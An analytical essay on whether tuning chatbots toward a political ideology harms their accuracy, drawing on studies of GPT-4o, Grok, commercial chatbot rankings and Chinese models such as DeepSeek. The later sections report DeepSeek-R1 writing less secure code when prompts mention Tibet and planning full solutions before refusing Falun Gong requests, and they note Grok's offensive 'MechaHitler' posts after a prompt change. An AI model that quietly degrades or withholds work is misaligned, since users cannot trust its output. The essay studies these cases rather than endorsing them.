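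The evidence of bias comes mainly from questions where the model's knowledge was weak, meaning it got only two or three of the six direct questions right. On these, it rejected the false claim all three times for 25% of the AfD questions, 8% of the CDU/CSU questions and none of the questions about the two left-wing parties. But that 25% is six of 24 questions, which probably cover only about four of the AfD's positions, since the researchers asked about six loaded questions per position. Where the model's knowledge was moderate, it rejected the claim all three times on 12% of the AfD questions and 13% of the SPD questions.

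The researchers also counted an answer as a rejection if it stated that the model had too little information to reply, which is the right response when that is true. They suggest another explanation, that GPT-4o may imitate how people challenge claims about controversial parties. Die Linke's second place in the table fits this, since the party is also further from the centre than the SPD or CDU/CSU.

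Testing whether suspicion of the AfD ever makes GPT-4o less accurate would require loaded questions that assume something *true*. A model that rejected every claim about the party would do very well on the published test but badly on these questions. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected answers to such questions but didn't analyse them.

### What depends on the answer

If training a model to be truthful moves it to the left, developers can't always make a model both as accurate as possible and politically centred. The executive order on "woke AI" requires both truth-seeking and neutrality, and in that case a company would have to choose between them on some subjects. Pushing a model to the right would probably also cause more errors than pushing it equally far to the left.

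That last expectation needs its own experiment. Fulay and colleagues trained models for truth and measured their politics, which doesn't show that changing a model's politics would change its accuracy. A model tuned to the right could keep every fact it had learned and only stop preferring the left-wing statement in each pair. The topic results also suggest that any such effect would vary by subject, since the truth-trained models preferred right-wing statements on taxation and the death penalty.

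If the lean comes from the political statements, the pretraining text or the labelling program, there is little reason to expect left-tuned and right-tuned models to differ in accuracy. Training a chatbot with a "truthful" reward model could still move it to the left unintentionally, but developers could correct the lean without making the model less accurate. They could check this by training the lean away and counting factual errors before and after, with a control model trained for the same length of time on something else.

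## What commercial and state-shaped models show

Companies change their chatbots' politics for reasons other than research, but researchers can treat each change as a rough natural experiment. The models are mostly larger and newer than those in the laboratory studies. However, companies usually change other things about a model at the same time, which makes the effect of the political change harder to isolate.

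| What a researcher compares | What differs besides ideology | How well this isolates ideology |
|---|---|---|
| One model with two different system prompts | Little, if the prompts have a similar length and style | Well |
| One model before and after retraining | The effects of retraining itself | Fairly well, and better with a control |
| Successive versions of one product | Often the training data, size and search tools too | Poorly |
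| Products from different companies | Nearly everything | Very poorly |

Most published evidence on commercial chatbots comes from the last two kinds of comparison. Much of it measures only political lean, which doesn't show whether a model gets its facts wrong.

### Grok's changes in 2025

Grok's owner has tried more openly than any other to change a chatbot's politics, apparently with some effect. Of the seven chatbots Brookings tested, only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed.

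In July 2025 xAI updated Grok to make it less politically correct, and the bot began posting antisemitic and far-right messages on X, calling itself "MechaHitler" in some of them. The company undid the changes, apologised and deleted the posts, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's account of an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams. In its apology, xAI blamed instructions that outdated code had given the bot, and said the underlying model had not changed. If so, Grok can't have lost any knowledge, because new instructions don't change a model's weights.

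This episode shows that a few instructions can make a model's output vile. It doesn't show whether Grok also became less accurate, because praise for Hitler is mostly a matter of values, and nobody seems to have counted Grok's factual errors before, during and after those days. Even so, people often cite the episode as proof that pushing a model to the right breaks it.

The New York Times gave successive versions of Grok questions from an ideology survey. By July 11, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Because the model had moved in both directions, even a careful count of factual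 errors across these versions would have been hard to interpret.

A better test would be fairly easy to run. xAI has published many of Grok's system prompts since May 2025, so a researcher could ask the same version of the model the same factual questions under an old prompt and a new one. Any difference in errors would have to come from the prompts.

### Grok as a fact-checker

People on X often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million fact-checking requests made to Grok and Perplexity, another AI search engine, from February to September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives later figures from the same project,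 based on 188 posts. There, Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers (57.9%) was much closer to their agreement with one another (59.3%).

Both bots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account, so xAI's changes to Grok in those months didn't make it reliably favor the right. The changes may still have made Grok rate Republicans' posts less harshly, but only a comparison with a version without them could settle that.

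Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok that software developers can use through an API. These agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. The way xAI sets up the public bot therefore seems to make it somewhat less accurate, though the reason may have nothing to do with politics.

In early 2026, Grok's verdicts still mostly matched those of Perplexity's model. Wack and Warren gave that model a sample of 600 requests that people had made to Grok in January and February. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Agreement between two bots is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people, because both bots search the same web and could repeat the same mistake. Readers also can't easily check Grok's reasoning, since only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most of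 the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Williams thinks commercial pressure explains why Grok remains fairly reliable. Musk loses little by posting false claims to his admirers, but a chatbot that did the same would lose users to its competitors. This explanation is plausible for mistakes that users notice, such as broken code or a wrong football score, but less convincing for political mistakes, since a user who already believes a falsehood won't leave when the chatbot repeats it.

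### Which way the products lean

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind six chatbots on political questions (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It classified each answer by whether it argued for the left, the right or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* report the results.

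| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab sells Arya as a conservative chatbot, but it gave a purely right-wing answer as rarely as ChatGPT did. Marketing is therefore an unreliable way to choose models for a study. Counting Arya's errors would not show how accurate a right-wing model is, because Arya leans left on these questions.

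Grok was balanced only on average, though Mediaite counts it among the most balanced of the six. It presented both sides less often than Arya or Claude did, and came out near the middle because its one-sided answers were split between the two sides. Google responded to the test by saying that Gemini doesn't favour any ideology, and Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally.

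A study published in October 2026 found a much sharper split. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. OpenAI objected that the study used a developer API and a prompt that demanded a choice, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' safeguards and produce much the same recommendations.

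Some of this lean may come from the web searches the models ran before answering. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. ChatGPT relied more on Wikipedia, news agencies and Reddit, and sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. When Parikh turned off web search for a sample of 30 races, Grok declined to choose in 27, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also noticed extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests.

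These figures don't measure the models' accuracy, because a voting recommendation is neither true nor false. They do suggest that a commercial model's politics may depend on its search results and hidden instructions as well as its training. A model that takes its facts from partisan websites could make partisan errors without having lost any knowledge.

### The Just Facts test

In August 2026, the American research group Just Facts ran a test that measured accuracy and political direction together, reported in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). AllSides' *Just Facts* places the group's founders on the right, and Media Bias/Fact Check's *Just Facts* rates the group right of centre with a mixed record on factual reporting.

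Just Facts asked four paid chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions, each about a falsehood that one political side spreads. One asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as President Trump has wrongly said. Another asked whether government funding per college student has risen or fallen since 2000, after inflation. It has risen by 31%, but Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders have claimed that it fell, counting only state and local money. Just Facts wrote its analysis plan before it began and used new accounts so that the chatbots couldn't adapt to a user's known views.

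| Chatbot | Right, where the falsehood comes from the right | Right, where it comes from the left | Wrong answers out of 100 | Sources that existed and were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 94% | 75% | 19 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 76% | 19 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 81% | 16 | 44% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73% | 84% | 20 | 32% |

The report gives a total of 74 wrong answers but doesn't break them down by chatbot. The numbers in the fourth column are calculated from the report's percentages, which fit a test with 33 questions about right-wing falsehoods and 67 about left-wing ones.

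Grok made nearly the same number of mistakes as ChatGPT and Gemini, but more of them favoured the right. Here, a model's politics affect the direction of its errors without much affecting the number. However, the test had twice as many left-wing traps as right-wing ones, which hides some of Grok's weakness. If the two kinds of question counted equally, Grok would be wrong 21.5% of the time and the other three models between 14% and 16.5%.

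Three of the four chatbots did worse on the left-wing traps, possibly because those were harder. But difficulty alone can't explain why Grok did better than ChatGPT on the left-wing traps and much worse on the right-wing ones, since all four chatbots answered the same questions. Just Facts also set out to test Hagendorff's claim that honest models must lean left. The three chatbots that leaned left were also more likely to accept the left's falsehoods, which counts somewhat against the idea that these models' lean comes purely from accuracy.

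The test was small, though. Grok's 73% and ChatGPT's 94% are only seven questions apart, and only ChatGPT showed a statistically significant gap between the two kinds of question. Many of the questions were already on the Just Facts website, and Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all cited or mentioned Just Facts while answering, so the test partly measured whether they found the published answers. Just Facts also warns that such precise questions may have made the chatbots look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use.

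The chatbots' sources were less reliable than their answers. Of the 419 sources they gave, only 46% existed and supported the chatbot's answer. Another 104 led to web pages that don't exist, and 15 stated the opposite of the answer. An invented web address is a clear case of hallucination, and all four chatbots gave many bad sources. Grok did worst, and ChatGPT did best even though its left-wing gap was larger than Claude's or Gemini's, so the results don't suggest that chatbots with a stronger political lean invent more sources.

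### A disputed answer

At least one answer in Just Facts' answer key is open to challenge. All four chatbots answered that the 2023 US violent crime rate was near its lowest in 50 years, according to Rzeczpospolita, a Polish newspaper drawing on a Fox News report. Just Facts marked this as a left-wing falsehood because Justice Department data show violent crime rising by 37% between 2020 and 2023.

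The government measures violent crime by counting the crimes that police record and by asking people, in the National Crime Victimization Survey, whether they have been victims. The 37% probably comes from the survey, which put the rate at 22.5 per 1,000 people in 2023, up from about 16 in 2020 (Fortune, 2024). But the 2023 rate was not statistically different from the 2019 rate, and *Criminal Victimization, 2023* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2024) describes it as at "prepandemic levels".

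The police figures support the chatbots more directly. PolitiFact checked a similar statement by Joe Biden about 2022 and found a rate of just under 370 violent crimes per 100,000 people, compared with 401 in 1972 and 461 in 1974. Only 2014 and 2019 had lower rates, at 364. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates that the rate fell from 407.3 in 2022 to 387.8 in 2023, but it uses a different method, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

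The 37% increase doesn't refute what the chatbots said, because a rate can rise steeply from an unusual low and still be near the bottom of its 50-year range. The crime analyst Jeff Asher also warns against using percentage changes from the survey at all. He told Popular Information that such figures ignore the survey's margin of error, and that the survey leaves out murder because it relies on interviews with victims. In his own newsletter, he argues that both measures put the 2022 rate far below that of the 1990s.

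Just Facts could fairly reply that "near" is vague and that the survey includes crimes the police never hear about, but both points make the question unsuitable for a test whose answers, in the group's words, "no informed person can honestly deny". The answer to another question also depends on how one reads a sentence, this time by Vice President JD Vance. ChatGPT and Gemini lost a mark for agreeing that he had called school shootings a "fact of life". Just Facts says he was describing the existence of "psychos" who want to make headlines.

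Marking the crime question as correct would help all four chatbots equally, so the contrast between Grok and the others would remain. It would have more effect on the only significant result, ChatGPT's gap between left-wing and right-wing traps. If three of ChatGPT's 17 errors on left-wing traps were counted as correct, that gap would no longer be significant on a standard test. The difference between Grok and the rest is therefore somewhat more robust than the claim that ChatGPT spreads more falsehoods from the left than from the right.

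### Why rankings across companies don't settle it

Forum AI, a company run by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, published a ranking of four chatbots by factual accuracy in May 2026, based on their answers to more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and almost 52% of Grok's did, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, and the others' tilted left.

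The direction of a model's politics explains little of the difference in factual accuracy among four commercial chatbots. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports accuracy scores of 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. Claude scores within two points of Grok, which leans in the opposite direction, and 32 points below ChatGPT, which leans the same way.

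The models' ranking also changes from one test to the next. Claude came close to last in Forum AI's test but made the fewest errors in Just Facts' test. On Jackson and colleagues' politically neutral questions, Grok 4 did at least as well as GPT-5. Combined with Forum AI's result, this is only weak evidence for the local version of the claim, that Grok is accurate except about politics, because the two tests used different versions of Grok, kinds of question and graders. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts. Anthropic asked to review the underlying data.

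Search tools can affect a model's accuracy more than anything a company does to its politics. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models checked claims with and without selected evidence. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy with the evidence, compared with 0.27 without it. A politically neutral model with a poor search tool could easily be less accurate than a partisan model with a good one.

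Tests based on the news make this worse, because models have to find facts newer than their training. Forum AI recorded errors in 44% of answers about breaking news and 26% of answers on older subjects. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports a study in which Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the conflict as it happened. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found similar errors in other companies' models, some of which misidentified footage from elsewhere as coming from Iran or Israel.

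The rankings also depend on how willing a company is to let its model decline to answer. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. On average, the chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. But they declined to answer 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among the prompts they answered, the 2024 rate was about 26% (18 ÷ 69), so roughly half of the apparent rise came from answering questions they used to refuse.

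Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Inflection, at 57%, and Perplexity, at 47%, had the worst results in NewsGuard's 2025 test. Neither company promotes its chatbot for its political views. Some prompts also assumed that the false claim was true or tried to trick the model into repeating it, so the ranking partly reflects how easily a user can mislead each chatbot.

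Companies' models also differ in training data, size and hidden instructions, most of which outsiders can't measure. With four or six products and at least as many differences between them, statistics can't separate the effect of ideology from the rest. Asking more questions only makes each score more precise. It helps more to compare the same model with and without a push toward an ideology, because that removes most of the other differences.

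### Chinese models

Chinese law requires AI services for the public to reflect "core socialist values", so the developers of DeepSeek and its domestic rivals have to control their models' answers on subjects like Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. This push is narrower than a general move to the left or right. DeepSeek gave mostly left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test, as GPT-5.5 did, because Chinese Communist Party doctrine barely covers American political debates.

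Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and were more often inaccurate. These gaps shrank on less sensitive questions. That is more informative than the gaps themselves, because a model that was simply worse, or trained on less political text, should have done badly on both kinds of question. The pattern fits the view that the damage is limited to the targeted subject. However, the models came from different companies, and censored training text would produce the same pattern as later tuning, so we can't tell from the study at which stage the errors arose.

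CrowdStrike, an American security company, made a cleaner comparison in November 2025 by giving the same model the same programming tasks and changing only the background details. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt mentioned nothing sensitive, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The weights were identical in both cases, so the model could still write safer code but did so less often.

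The model also refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases it planned a full solution in its written reasoning before refusing, which is a clear example of withheld knowledge.

CrowdStrike doubted that anyone had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the party's line had taught it to associate certain words with something bad, which had side effects in unrelated work, much like the emergent misalignment described by Betley and colleagues. This is only a guess, since nobody outside DeepSeek has seen the training. Insecure code also isn't a hallucination, but the result makes it harder to assume that political training affects only political answers, since these were programming tasks that mentioned politics only in passing.

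Chinese state influence can also reach Western chatbots without any tuning. In Forum AI's test, 35% of answers to foreign policy questions cited state-controlled sources such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. ChatGPT did so in 51% of its answers and Grok in 44%. An error copied from one of those sites would look the same to a user as one from the model's training.

### Retraining DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so others could try to remove its political line. Perplexity did this in February 2025 and released the result as R1 1776. Its staff identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, collected about 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained R1 further on factual answers to those prompts. Perplexity reported that the new model answered questions on these subjects and did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

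This natural experiment is far better evidence than a ranking of companies, because the two models share a design, a size and nearly all of their training, and differ mainly in the extra tuning. The tuning removed an ideological line, whereas most of the other evidence comes from adding one. If the line had damaged R1's general abilities in a reversible way, removing it should have raised the mathematics scores. They stayed about the same, which is mild evidence against the claim that pushing a model toward an ideology makes it less accurate in general.

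This is only weak evidence because the retraining itself may have done some harm that cancelled out a benefit. A control would help, such as a copy of R1 retrained on 40,000 prompts about Chinese cooking. Mathematics and reasoning are also poor tests of factual recall, which was the same problem with the arithmetic scores for Graham and colleagues' models. And Perplexity had an interest in reporting no damage, because it wanted to offer the model to its own customers.

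R1 1776 can't show whether the original R1 had lost the censored facts or was withholding them. Perplexity's training answers contained facts about the censored subjects, so a model that had never learned what happened in Tiananmen Square could have learned it from them. To find out, someone could retrain R1 only on other censored subjects, such as Tibet and Xinjiang, and then ask it about the massacre. R1's weights are public, so any laboratory with enough computing power could try this.
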